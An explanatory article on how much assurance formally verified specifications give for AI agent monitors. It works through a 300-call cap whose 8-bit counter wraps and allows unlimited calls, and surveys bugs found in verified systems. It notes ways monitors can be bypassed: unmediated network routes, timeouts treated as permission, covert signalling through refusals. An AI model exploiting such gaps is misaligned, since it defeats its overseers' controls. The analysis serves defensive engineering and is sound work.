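# How much assurance a verified specification gives when its implementation is unchecked

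## The steps between a proved specification and a running monitor

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that acts by calling tools to read files, send messages, move money or run commands. A monitor observes those actions and reports or blocks the ones that break a stated rule. Engineers can describe a monitor mathematically and have a computer check a proof that the description has the properties they want. A person or a tool must then translate the description into the program code or circuit that runs, and often nobody verifies that translation. In that case the proof covers only the description, and how much assurance it gives about the running monitor depends on every step between the two.

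### What a monitor does

A running monitor receives an event, normally a tool call that the agent has requested but that has not yet run, and returns a verdict that determines whether the call goes ahead. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users install a short script that runs before each command. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the script returns "deny" for any command containing `rm -rf`, which deletes a directory and everything in it, so the command never executes. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents follows the same pattern, but also allows the tool's input to be changed instead of the call being refused.

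The check can also run at a gateway between the agent and its tools. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service that does this. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service intercepts all agent traffic through the gateway and evaluates each request against the customer's rules before the agent can use the tool.

The deletion script can decide from the command alone. Other rules need memory, such as a rule that an approval must come before a transfer. In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that pauses each pending call, compares it with the record of the agent's actions so far in the run, and blocks it if it would break a rule. A cap is a simpler rule that needs memory. Suppose an operator wants an agent to make at most 300 external calls (requests to services outside the operator's own system) per session.

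### Specifications and proof assistants

A formal specification is a precise mathematical description of what the monitor must do. For the cap, it could require that the monitor return at most 300 "allow" verdicts for any finite sequence of requests in a session. This sets a limit but gives no procedure for staying within it. The procedure is in the model, an executable formal version of the monitor, and the theorems are about the model.

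Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020) illustrate the difference in *QED at Large*, a survey of formally verified software, with the small problem of deciding whether a string such as "aaab" matches a pattern such as a\*b (any number of a's, then one b). They first write rules that define matching. Then they write a function that returns yes or no, and prove in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, that its answers agree with the rules. After the proof, they translate the function into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, so that it can run in practice.

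A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is a program in which people write definitions, state theorems and construct proofs, and which checks every step. Finding a proof may take a lot of complex software, but only a small core program, the kernel, can accept one. Paulson (2017) traces this design to Robin Milner's Edinburgh LCF system, in which only the kernel could create theorems, so faulty automation written by a user could never get an invalid theorem accepted. Such checkers can be short enough for a person to read. Ringer and colleagues mention a checker for proofs about machine code that has fewer than 2,700 lines.

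Users can still misjudge what the kernel has accepted. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, explains that the tick marks beside a theorem appear even when an earlier result it depends on contains a `sorry`. A command that lists every axiom behind the theorem exposes the gap. For proofs that might be meant to mislead, a category in which the manual includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs, it recommends a tool that re-checks the result with several independently written kernels. Users must still assume that Lean's logic is sound, that no bug affects all the checkers at once, and that the theorem's statement contains no mistake.

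### From intention to deployment

The first step starts from the operator's intention, and the phrase "300 calls per session" leaves much of it unspecified. In AWS's service the caller supplies the session ID, and AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a new session starts a new count. A per-session limit therefore doesn't limit the caller's total activity. When a rule counts the same kind of action it is deciding on, the count includes the current request, so an off-by-one error is easy to make.

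InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives a subtler example, which comes from AWS. Dogwood is the language in which AWS customers write rules about an agent's past calls. An operator wants to cap total transfers at $5,000, and three transfers of $2,000 arrive at once, before any has settled. A rule that adds up responses allows all three because there are no responses yet. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, and it then refuses the third transfer.

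A proof assistant would accept a correct proof about either version. Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but, as the Lean Language Reference points out, not that it is the statement somebody intended. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked correctness proof, write that proofs show "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". People therefore have to catch the errors at this step by reading the specification and trying it on cases where they know the right answer. Ringer and colleagues suggest testing with strings that should match and strings that should not. Software helps to some extent. AWS's tool for turning plain-English rules into formal ones checks for results that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. However, InfoQ reports that conditions on past events do not support this kind of automated analysis,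 and a call cap is such a condition.

A machine-checked proof connects the specification to the model, and no other step in the chain has such a strict check built in. If the model's author types n > 300 instead of n ≥ 300, the model permits a 301st call, so the theorem is false and the kernel will reject any attempted proof of it.

The model is simplified, however. Paulson notes that any formalised implementation must leave out some details of the actual one. Modellers may treat finite-precision arithmetic as exact, encryption as unbreakable or hardware as infinitely fast. If they leave out too much, their proofs will not cover some of the ways the real system can fail. Finding out whether they have done so takes professional judgement and systematic testing, and Paulson calls it a misconception that formal proof makes testing unnecessary.

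The next step is implementation, in which someone writes the source code. Li and colleagues, for example, give VIGIL's policy language an exact mathematical meaning, and the monitor that enforces it is a prototype of roughly 7,000 lines of Python. The programmer may make ordinary mistakes, such as reversing a comparison, letting an error handler reset a counter, or letting two threads read the same count before either has updated it. When a programmer translates the model by hand, the proof assistant doesn't check the code, so the theorem stays proved even if the code is wrong. A reviewer or a test may catch the mistake. Otherwise, it may go unnoticed until a 301st call appears in the logs.

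A compiler turns the source code into a binary that a processor can run. For a hardware monitor, engineers write RTL, a description of registers and logic in a language such as Verilog, and a synthesis tool turns it into a netlist, the list of gates for the chip. Compilers and synthesis tools are large programs and have bugs. Ringer and colleagues report that one test generator found 79 bugs in the C compiler GCC and 202 in its rival LLVM.

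*Trust*, a guide to what users of Lean rely on, reproduces Mario Carneiro's list of what they must trust. To believe a theorem about a Lean program, one must trust the logic, the kernel and the machine that ran the check. To believe the same theorem about the compiled program, one must also trust the Lean compiler, which produces C, and clang and LLVM, which turn the C into an executable. If a programmer has replaced a Lean function with faster code, that code must also match the original. Tests of the finished binary can expose compiler bugs that reading the source will not reveal.

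The binary runs on a chip, which can have errors of its own. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor turned out to make mistakes in floating-point division, so a correct program could compute wrong quotients on it. Intel recalled millions of chips at a cost of $475 million, and Paulson cites the episode as a reason for formal verification. A chip can also fail without a design flaw. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, if a cosmic ray changes a bit of memory, the proof's predictions no longer apply, and ordinary testing doesn't help either.

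The monitor also has to be in the right place, because even a correct monitor on a sound chip cannot check an action that never reaches it. Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every relevant action pass through the monitor. This requirement is part of the older idea of a reference monitor. The US standards institute NIST, in a control reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, defines a reference monitor as tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

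Real deployments meet the "always invoked" condition only within limits. AWS's rules apply only to tool traffic that goes through the gateway. Its rules about past calls do not control requests between a gateway and a target in a different account or region. Where a request passes through a customer's own infrastructure, AWS requires the customer to forward an identifying token. VIGIL relies on a collector of tool calls that Li and colleagues assume to be complete, and it cannot observe what a script computes without a tool call. Neither a proof assistant nor a compiler can detect that an agent has a second route to the network, so whoever designs or audits the deployment has to find it.

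### Validation, verification and refinement

*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes validation from verification for monitors written in Copilot, a language used at NASA for drones and rovers. Validation means checking whether the monitor enforces the properties that people intended, while verification means checking whether the code that runs correctly implements the monitor's formal meaning.

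Success in choosing a rule is no evidence of success in implementing it, or the reverse. The Dogwood rule that sums responses will let all three transfers through even if its code is flawless, and a well-chosen rule is of little use if its code miscounts. How much assurance a proved specification gives about an unchecked implementation is a question of verification, which assumes that the specification is right and examines what follows for the running monitor.

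Verification aims to show that an implementation refines its specification, meaning that the specification allows everything the implementation does. The implementation may do less than the specification allows. A monitor that refused every call would be useless, but it would still refine the 300-call specification because zero is at most 300. Refining a model can be stricter. If the model gives exactly one verdict for each request, code that refines it must always return that verdict.

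The trusted computing base consists of everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved correct. "Trusted" means that people depend on it, whether or not they have good reason to. Ringer and colleagues credit the concept to a 1981 paper by Rushby. For verified software, they include the formal models of components such as the processor, which may be inaccurate; components with no formal model, such as the linker or the operating system; and the tools that check the proofs. The verification boundary separates the parts that proofs cover from the parts that people trust without proof.

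Further verification can reduce how much of a system must be trusted without proof. The 2009 proof of seL4 connected the specification with the kernel's C code, which left the compiler and linker in the trusted computing base. The developers later added an automatic check of the binary, which removed both from the trusted base on the processor architectures it supports. About 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version and 1,200 lines of boot code are still assumed to be correct, as is the hardware. The developers consider these assumptions much more likely to cause trouble than the logic or the prover.

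### The 300-call monitor

The model of the cap keeps a single natural number, n, which counts the calls it has permitted in the session and starts at 0. In Lean it takes a few lines:

```lean
inductive Verdict where
  | allow
  | deny

def step (n : Nat) : Verdict × Nat :=
  if n ≥ 300 then (.deny, n) else (.allow, n + 1)
```

For each request, `step` takes the current count and returns a verdict and the new count. If the count is below 300, it allows the call and adds one; otherwise it denies the call and leaves the count unchanged. A session is a sequence of any number of requests, and the monitor applies `step` to each in order.

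The theorem is: *no session contains more than 300 permitted calls.*

The proof is by induction on the number of requests. It is easiest to prove the slightly stronger claim that, after any number of requests, n equals the number of calls permitted so far and n ≤ 300. Before the first request both numbers are 0, so the claim holds. Now suppose it holds after k requests and another request arrives.

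- If n ≥ 300, `step` denies the call. Neither n nor the number of permitted calls changes, so the claim still holds.
- If n < 300, `step` allows the call. Both numbers go up by one and remain equal. Since n was at most 299, it is now at most 300.

The claim therefore holds after k + 1 requests, and by induction after any number of them. The second case depends on n + 1 always being exactly one more than n, which is true for natural numbers and so familiar that a reader may overlook it.

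An engineer now writes the real monitor by hand, and stores the count in an 8-bit counter.

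## What the proof does and does not imply about the implementation

The theorem that no session contains more than 300 permitted calls is about the Lean function `step`. It applies to the engineer's code only if that code behaves as `step` does.

### The refinement argument

Write M for the model, I for the implementation and P for the property that people want. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

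- M satisfies P.
- I refines M.
- Therefore I satisfies P.

A proof assistant has checked the first premise for the cap. The second needs a proof of its own.

Each time the monitor answers a request, it produces an event consisting of the request and the verdict. A run's trace is its sequence of events. A trace satisfies the cap if at most 300 of its events have the verdict "allow". I refines M if every trace of I is also a trace of M.

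People usually prove refinement by finding a forward simulation. Lynch and Vaandrager (1995), in *Forward and Backward Simulations I. Untimed Systems*, define this as a relation R between the states of the implementation and the states of the model. In its simplest form it must meet two conditions:

- **Start.** R relates every starting state of I to some starting state of M.
- **Step.** Suppose R relates state c of I to state m of M, and I can move from c to c′ with event e. Then M can move from m to some m′ with the same event e, and R relates c′ to m′.

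The full definition allows one step of the code to correspond to several steps of the model or to none, as long as the visible events agree. A program can therefore write to a log between verdicts without invalidating the proof.

**Theorem.** If there is a forward simulation from I to M, and every trace of M satisfies P, then every trace of I satisfies P.

**Proof.** Take any run of I, with states c₀, c₁, c₂, … and events e₁, e₂, …. By the start condition, M has a starting state m₀ that R relates to c₀. Now suppose that M has produced the first k events and reached a state mₖ that R relates to cₖ. The implementation's next step produces eₖ₊₁ and leads to cₖ₊₁. By the step condition, M can also produce eₖ₊₁ and reach a state mₖ₊₁ that R relates to cₖ₊₁. By induction, M has a run with exactly the same events. The trace of I is therefore a trace of M, so it satisfies P. ∎

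The method is practical because the proof requires reasoning about only one step at a time, rather than whole sessions. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies a version of the theorem to the software between an AI agent and its tools.

The conclusion does not follow without the second premise. A program that answers "allow" to every request breaks the cap at call 301, even though the Lean theorem about `step` is still true.

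The lack of a proof that the code refines the model doesn't show that the code is wrong. A program that rejected every call after the 255th would obey the cap, even though it would not refine the model, which allows the 256th. Until somebody examines the code, the proof doesn't establish whether it obeys the cap.

### Where the 8-bit counter fails

The engineer's code is a direct translation of the model into C:

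```c
uint8_t n = 0;

verdict step(void) {
    if (n >= 300) return DENY;
    n = n + 1;
    return ALLOW;
}
```

A reviewer who compares the implementation with the Lean version line by line will find the same test, addition and two verdicts, but the counter has a different type. A `uint8_t` holds whole numbers from 0 to 255, and adding 1 to 255 gives 0. The counter therefore never reaches 300, so the test on the first line of the function never succeeds. A compiler may warn that the comparison is always false, but by default a warning does not stop the build.

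| Call | Model's verdict | Model's n afterwards | Code's verdict | Code's n afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | allow | 255 | allow | 255 |
| 256 | allow | 256 | allow | 0 |
| 300 | allow | 300 | allow | 44 |
| 301 | deny | 300 | allow | 45 |

After 300 permitted calls, the counter reads 300 − 256 = 44, so the code allows call 301, which the model denies. The code has no reachable state in which it denies a call, so it allows every later call as well. Its verdicts match the model's for the first 300 calls, so a session of 300 calls or fewer does not reveal the error.

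Someone who tried to prove that this code refines the model would find the defect. The natural relation to try is that the code's counter equals the model's n. Both start at 0, and the relation holds for the first 255 calls. On the 256th, n goes from 255 to 256 while the counter goes from 255 to 0. Both the model and the code output "allow", but the new states are not equal, so the step condition fails.

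Someone attempting the proof might then weaken the relation to require only that the two numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 256. The weaker relation holds after the 256th call, when the numbers are 256 and 0, and after the 300th, when they are 300 and 44. But on the next request the code produces "allow", while from n = 300 the model can only produce "deny". Because the verdicts differ, the model has no step with the same event, and the step condition fails.

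No choice of relation can be a forward simulation here. If one were, the theorem above would make 301 permitted calls a trace of the model, and the Lean proof rules that out. Lynch and Vaandrager also prove a converse for models that, like this one, have a single starting state and at most one next state for each event. If every finite trace of the code is a trace of such a model, then a forward simulation exists. A correct program therefore always has one, although someone still has to find it.

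With a 16-bit counter, which goes up to 65,535, equality works as the relation between the model's count and the implementation's. If n is below 300, the model and the implementation both allow the call and add 1, giving at most 300, which is far too low for the counter to wrap. If n is 300 or more, both deny the call and leave the count unchanged. These two cases are the whole refinement proof, which is shorter than the proof about the model.

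### Which properties carry over

The cap is a safety property, meaning that it forbids some bad event. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes such an event as one that an observer can detect after finitely many steps and that nothing later can undo. A 301st permitted call meets both conditions. The theorem shows that refinement preserves safety properties of single runs.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happen, for example that every request eventually receive a verdict. Forward simulation alone does not show that an implementation satisfies such a property. A monitor that answers nine requests correctly and then hangs would still pass the simulation check, because the model can match every step the monitor takes. Clarkson and Schneider state that refinement never invalidates a property of single runs, but they compare complete, infinite runs,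 while forward simulation checks only the steps the program takes.

Attie (2008), in *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems*, sets out what else a proof needs. It must define which runs of the implementation count as live, typically those in which the scheduler eventually runs every process that stays ready and the network delivers every message. It must then show that each live trace of the implementation is a live trace of the model. Attie expresses the requirement with pairs of sets of states, Red and Green. A run that passes through Red infinitely often must also pass through Green infinitely often. For a monitor that handles one request at a time, Red could be the states in which a request is waiting and Green the states in which none is. A run in which a request waited forever would then violate the requirement. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward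 Simulation* (2021) also treats the loss of liveness under forward simulation as a known result.

Refinement can destroy secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so an observer who sees a 1 learns nothing for certain. A program that always outputs the secret bit refines this system, because every run of the program is also a possible run of the system. Refinement doesn't preserve secrecy here because secrecy is a property of the whole set of runs, and whether one run leaks depends on which other runs were possible.

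A monitor can leak in the same way. The specification of the cap limits the number of "allow" verdicts but lets the monitor refuse any call. Suppose the code refuses a call whenever the next bit of a stored password is 1. It still permits at most 300 calls, so it refines the specification, yet an agent can read the password from its own refusals. The model, by contrast, determines every verdict, so code that refines it cannot hide a message in the verdicts.

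The code can still leak through anything that the simulation relation ignores. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an operating system in which one thread may send messages to another but must learn nothing in return. One version of the `send` function reports an error when the receiver's queue is full. If the relation compares only the contents of the queues, this version refines the abstract design, but the receiver can signal to the sender by filling or emptying its queue. The same function adds 1 to a shared counter before checking whether the policy permits the message, and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. The final state is correct, but a thread on another processor can read the counter before the subtraction.

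*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) discusses this problem as the "refinement paradox", with malicious developers in mind. Several concrete representations may stand for one abstract value, and a developer can store information in the choice between them. In the repaired monitor, counts from 0 to 300 need only nine of the counter's 16 bits. A relation that compared only those nine would leave seven bits where a developer could hide information.

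Researchers have devised stricter forms of refinement for such cases. Alur, Černý and Zdancewic's *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement* defines one under which the implementation leaks a secret only if the specification leaks it too. Sun and colleagues require that each step of the code either leave what other threads can observe unchanged or match a model step that the security policy treats the same way. Clarkson and Schneider prove that even ordinary refinement preserves every security policy whose violation shows up in a finite set of finite runs, including one that requires the system to look deterministic to users without clearance.

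Most models leave out timing and memory use, so a refinement proof establishes nothing about either in the implementation. `step` does not model time, so a program that took ten minutes to reach each verdict would still refine it. If the software that calls the monitor treated a timeout as permission, those calls would go ahead unchecked. Sun and colleagues leave timing out of what an observer can see and restrict their result to leaks through stored state. Modellers can include time, as Lynch and Vaandrager do in *Forward and Backward Simulations II. Timing-Based Systems*, where nearly all their results for untimed systems have counterparts. Memory use is also missing from the Lean model, in which n is a natural number with no upper limit and no size in bytes. A memory limit is a non-functional requirement. Coglio (2025), in *Pop-Refinement*, proposes starting from a description of the permitted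 program texts and argues that this captures more such requirements than existing methods do.

### The dispute over proving programs correct

Even if the engineer installs the 16-bit counter and proves the simulation, the I in that proof is still a mathematical description of the code, with rules for what `n + 1` means, and not the electrical activity in a processor. In the late 1980s there was an angry dispute, mostly in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American computing society, about whether a proof can ever establish anything about the running machine.

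In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that the term "program verification" confuses algorithms with programs. Algorithms are logical structures that people can prove theorems about. Programs are causal models of those structures, and they make a physical machine do something. Knowledge of what a physical machine will do comes from experience and is never certain. Fetzer concluded that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee how programs perform.

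His main target was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who in 1969 had called programming "an exact science" in which all the consequences of running a program could be deduced from its text. Barwise (1989) quoted that passage in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, and the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to complain that Barwise had left out the words "in any given environment". Barwise answered that the missing words did not settle the matter, because "environment" could mean the program's physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

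In *Editorial Process Verification*, a furious letter to the magazine, ten computer scientists, many of them verification specialists, accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart et al., 1989). They denied that verification was meant to give an absolute guarantee about hardware, and pointed to technical papers that carefully stated the limits of proof. Fetzer replied by distinguishing absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which does apply to them but is not conclusive. He praised a forthcoming paper by Avra Cohn, who had worked on proofs about the VIPER chip, and expressed surprise that she was among his critics.

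Barwise summarises other replies that engaged more directly with the argument. Bevier, Smith and Young held that verifiers could describe a computer all the way down to its logic gates. They thought the remaining gap, between a physical AND gate and the Boolean AND function, was too small to matter, and that anyone who denied a useful relation between the two would have to give up physics as well. Dobson and Randell argued that verifiers had oversold their work and that Fetzer had confused the reasons why a program runs correctly with the evidence for believing that it will. They regarded a proof as such evidence, since experience can refute the claim that a program will run correctly but never prove it.

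Barwise thought both camps were prone to the Fallacy of Identification, his term for treating a mathematical model as if it were the thing it models. A theorem about a model holds of the world to the extent that the model fits. This is true of all applied mathematics, and people still use it to predict orbits. He added that computers are among the easier things to model, because people built them and know how they work, but he worried more about their users and surroundings.

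McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply, distinguished two kinds of specification in a way that also fits monitors. His example is a program that directs aircraft to land. An input-output specification requires the program to clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a mathematical question that one can answer from the program's text. The other kind of specification requires that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on sensors, radios and pilots who obey instructions. For the call monitor, "returns at most 300 'allow' verdicts" is an input-output specification, while "the agent makes at most 300 external calls" also depends on things outside the program.

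The claim that verification is impossible is also too strong logically. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, points out that one line of logic can prove that a real program running on real hardware satisfies a specification equivalent to TRUE, a condition that everything meets. This refutes the universal claim, but such a specification forbids nothing, so the proof doesn't help someone who wants a working monitor.

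By 1990 the two sides had moved closer. Fetzer wrote in an online post, *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), that proofs give relative, inconclusive evidence about performance and should be one method among several. He thought proof alone might be enough for a video game, but that a radiation therapy machine also needs testing. Charlie Martin, who had been arguing against him, replied that he found almost nothing to disagree with. Another participant, Ralph Johnson, objected that it was misleading to single out proofs as inconclusive, because nothing, including testing, provides a conclusive guarantee.

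Fetzer was right on the narrow point that no theorem excludes a failing transistor, and his critics mostly conceded it. But the 8-bit counter's error is in its code. The hardware works perfectly, the rules of 8-bit arithmetic are exact, and anyone can deduce from the program text that the verdict at call 301 will be wrong. A refinement proof would have exposed the error. Remaining uncertainty about physical machines is therefore a poor reason to omit the proof about the code.

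### What the proof is worth without the refinement step

A proof about the model still removes errors from the design. Suppose the designers share the load between two gateways, each with its own counter and its own limit of 300. Each gateway obeys its limit, but together they permit 600 calls. The theorem about the session is false in a model of that design, so the attempt to prove it fails before anyone has written the production code. Sun and colleagues found design errors while working on a proof about ARINC 653, a standard for operating systems that keep programs in separate partitions. Earlier work had reported two covert channels, or hidden routes for information, in the single-core version. Sun and colleagues found that the multicore version had both, so every faithful implementation of that design would have had the leaks. They then revised the mechanism and proved the revision secure.

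Testers can also use the model as a precise reference. Because `step` is executable, they can run it to get the expected verdict for any sequence of requests, rather than working out by hand what "300 calls per session" means for request 301. The proof can help them choose which sequences to try. Its induction relies on n + 1 being exactly one more than n, so the code must preserve that fact wherever it adds. This could fail at the largest value the counter can hold. A run of 301 requests exposes the fault, which a test of the first few dozen calls would miss.

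The proof also shortens the search for a fault. If a 301st call appears in the logs and there is no proof, investigators must consider whether the counting method itself is flawed. With a proof, they can set that possibility aside, provided the theorem states the right property, and look instead at the steps the proof does not cover, from the source code to the route the call took. McCarthy adds that the machine's manual may describe the machine incorrectly, which is easy to forget. In the 300-call monitor, investigators would find the fault in the C code, which nobody has verified.

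## Defects found in and around formally verified software

Researchers have searched formally verified software for defects since at least 2011. They have found many, nearly always in the parts that the proofs did not cover or in the descriptions that the proofs relied on.

### CompCert

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it generates behaves as the source program does. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it alongside ten other compilers. They used Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each of which prints a checksum of its variables when it finishes. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. This method works only if each program has a single correct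 meaning, but the C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and another 52 unspecified. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding them.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that found more than 325 bugs. Every compiler tested, including CompCert, crashed on valid programs and also silently generated wrong code. One version of CompCert miscompiled a function that returns the value of `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is 0 or 1, so the function should always return 1, but the compiled program returned 0. This bug and five like it were in CompCert's unverified front end, which turns C source text into the form where the proof begins.

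Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. The compiler generated an instruction with an offset too large for its 16-bit field, because the description did not limit the offset's size. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but the real processor has no such instruction. The assembler rejected the code, so no faulty program resulted.

Yang and colleagues found no errors in CompCert's middle end, the part of a compiler that optimises the program, but they found bugs there in all the other compilers they tested. CompCert's main developer responded to the bug reports by extending the verified part to cover the type conversions behind the front-end bugs. Yang's team then tested the development version for about six CPU-years without finding another case of wrong code.

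Eleven years later, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, reviewed everything that could make CompCert or two of its variants generate incorrect code. All the problems they found were outside the verified parts. Two were in the front end's handling of rare cases in C's rules, and most were in the last stage, where unverified OCaml code expands the compiler's internal instructions into real ones and prints them as text. For some multiply-and-add instructions, this code printed the operands in the wrong order. In one variant, it printed "and" instead of "nand". A faulty test in the routine for copying blocks of memory produced incorrect programs on four processor families, with no error message at any stage.

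Monniaux and Boulmé attribute these bugs to tedious code, many special cases and a lack of systematic tests. They found none caused by Rocq's extraction or by CompCert's use of axioms, and they suggest academics worry too much about both.

They also found mistakes in the formal description of the assembly language. Some internal instructions overwrite registers that the description listed as untouched. This seems not to have broken any programs, because the compiler never kept anything important in those registers. But a developer could have added a common optimisation that relied on those registers staying unchanged, and proved it correct. The compiler would then have generated bad code even though every proof still held.

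### Three distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and has machine-checked proofs that its servers follow a protocol for keeping the copies consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code, writing tests, and using a tool they built to duplicate network packets, interrupt disk writes and return spurious errors from the operating system.

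Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the thin unverified code that connects the proved protocol to the network and the disk. Nine of these made servers crash or hang. Verdi's shim treated each read from a network connection as a whole request, and crashed when it got only part of one. It also discarded the old copy of its saved state before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. A client could insert a second command into the arguments of the first, because the code separated commands with newlines and did not check for newlines inside the arguments.

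One of these bugs is hard to classify. A function that Rocq generated from verified code overflowed the stack when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof, like most, did not cover memory use. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the failure to the environment in which the code runs.

Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's servers discard duplicate requests so that they don't carry out the same request twice. The researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the server still passed verification because the specification did not require the feature. IronFleet's developers didn't accept that this was a bug, saying they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include the feature. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. In Chapar, a check in a sample client repeated the condition of the branch it was in,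 so it could never fail.

The remaining three bugs were in IronFleet's verification tools. Whenever the underlying prover crashed, the build program misread the verifier's output and reported success for any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The prover did crash, because somebody had packaged its 64-bit version with 32-bit libraries. A developer could have gone on building servers for some time without noticing that they were not being verified.

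Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study, looked specifically for protocol errors, and found none. They also reviewed a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, where 12 of the 555 bugs they sampled were protocol errors. They caution against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users to report bugs.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* attributes the lack of bugs found in the verified protocol code to redundancy. In ordinary software, one programming mistake is enough to cause a failure. Verified code can violate its specification only if the programmer makes a mistake and a flaw in the specification or verifier hides it. The unverified shim layer lacks this protection, but together with the specification and auxiliary tools it is often only a few hundred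 lines, so thorough testing is practical. The study's testing toolkit focuses on these parts and detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

### lean-zip and the Lean runtime

lean-zip is a Lean implementation of the zlib compression library, which ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. One of its main theorems is that, for any input smaller than a gigabyte, compressing the data and then decompressing it returns the original. Two functions that simply copied their input would satisfy that theorem too, but the proofs also cover the compression format and the checksums.

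*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an April 2026 test in which an AI agent attacked lean-zip, a formally verified program. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of mutated inputs, for about 19 hours. It also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

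It did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ library that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, with the extra 24 for a header, and computed the sum in 64 bits. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits, the sum wrapped around to 23. The program then read data into a 23-byte space as if it had room for n bytes, and overwrote the memory beyond it. A crafted 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger this. The 300-call monitor's counter has the same error, but with 8 bits instead of 64.

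The agent also found a crash in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. The parser takes the content size listed in a header and requests that much memory without checking it, even if the size is several exabytes. The `unzip` program checks the listed size against the size of the file. lean-zip's developers had proved no theorems about the parser.

The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, but the developers fixed it quickly. Lean's release notes (2026) list the fix in versions 4.29.1 and 4.28.1, both dated 14 April. The runtime now reports that it is out of memory. The developers also added checks to the other places where it allocates memory, so a similar overflow there would cause a crash instead of corrupting data.

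The 105 million clean runs test the theorems less than they appear to. The fuzzers were looking for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's type system prevents most memory errors even in programs with no proofs. The agent itself gave the type system much of the credit. The fuzzers would not necessarily detect a decompressor that silently returned the wrong data, which is the failure that the main theorem rules out.

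### libcrux and hpke-rs

The most heated case concerns two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs, from the company Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in them, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. Nadim Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, performs cryptographic audits. Its first post on the subject, *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), objected to Cryspen's marketing, which described libcrux as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance".

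Several of the nine are serious. One caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. A second is another counter overflow, this time in hpke-rs, which numbers its encrypted messages in 32 bits and uses the number to produce a value that must never repeat under the same key. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter in a release build silently returns to zero and the values start to repeat. With one common encryption method, this lets an attacker forge messages. In a third, the library omitted a mandatory check on incoming public keys, so an attacker could force the shared secret to be zero.

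Three of the four faults in specifications and proofs concern ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to withstand quantum computers. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", describes them in detail. ML-KEM's decompression step multiplies a number by 3,329, divides by 2^d for some small d, and rounds to the nearest integer. The usual way to round a division is to add half the divisor first and then round down, so the specification should have added 2^(d−1). It added 1,664, which is correct for the compression function, where the divisor is 3,329. With d = 1, decompressing 0 gives 832 under the specification and 0 under the standard.

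A second specification adds polynomials in two different representations without first converting one of them. The third fault is a lemma stating that certain 12-bit values all fit in a single bit. Someone apparently copied it from the one-bit case and forgot to change the number.

The library's Rust code was correct in all three cases, so these faults caused no wrong results. They survived because no program had checked the proofs. Cryspen's developers write their proofs in F\*, which, like Lean, lets people accept a statement without proof. The build accepted the proof connecting the encryption code to its specification in this way. By default it also accepted the slowest modules unchecked, including the one with the false lemma, and Symbolic Software found no script in the repository that turned the checking on. Cryspen's status page still listed the lemma's module as fully verified.

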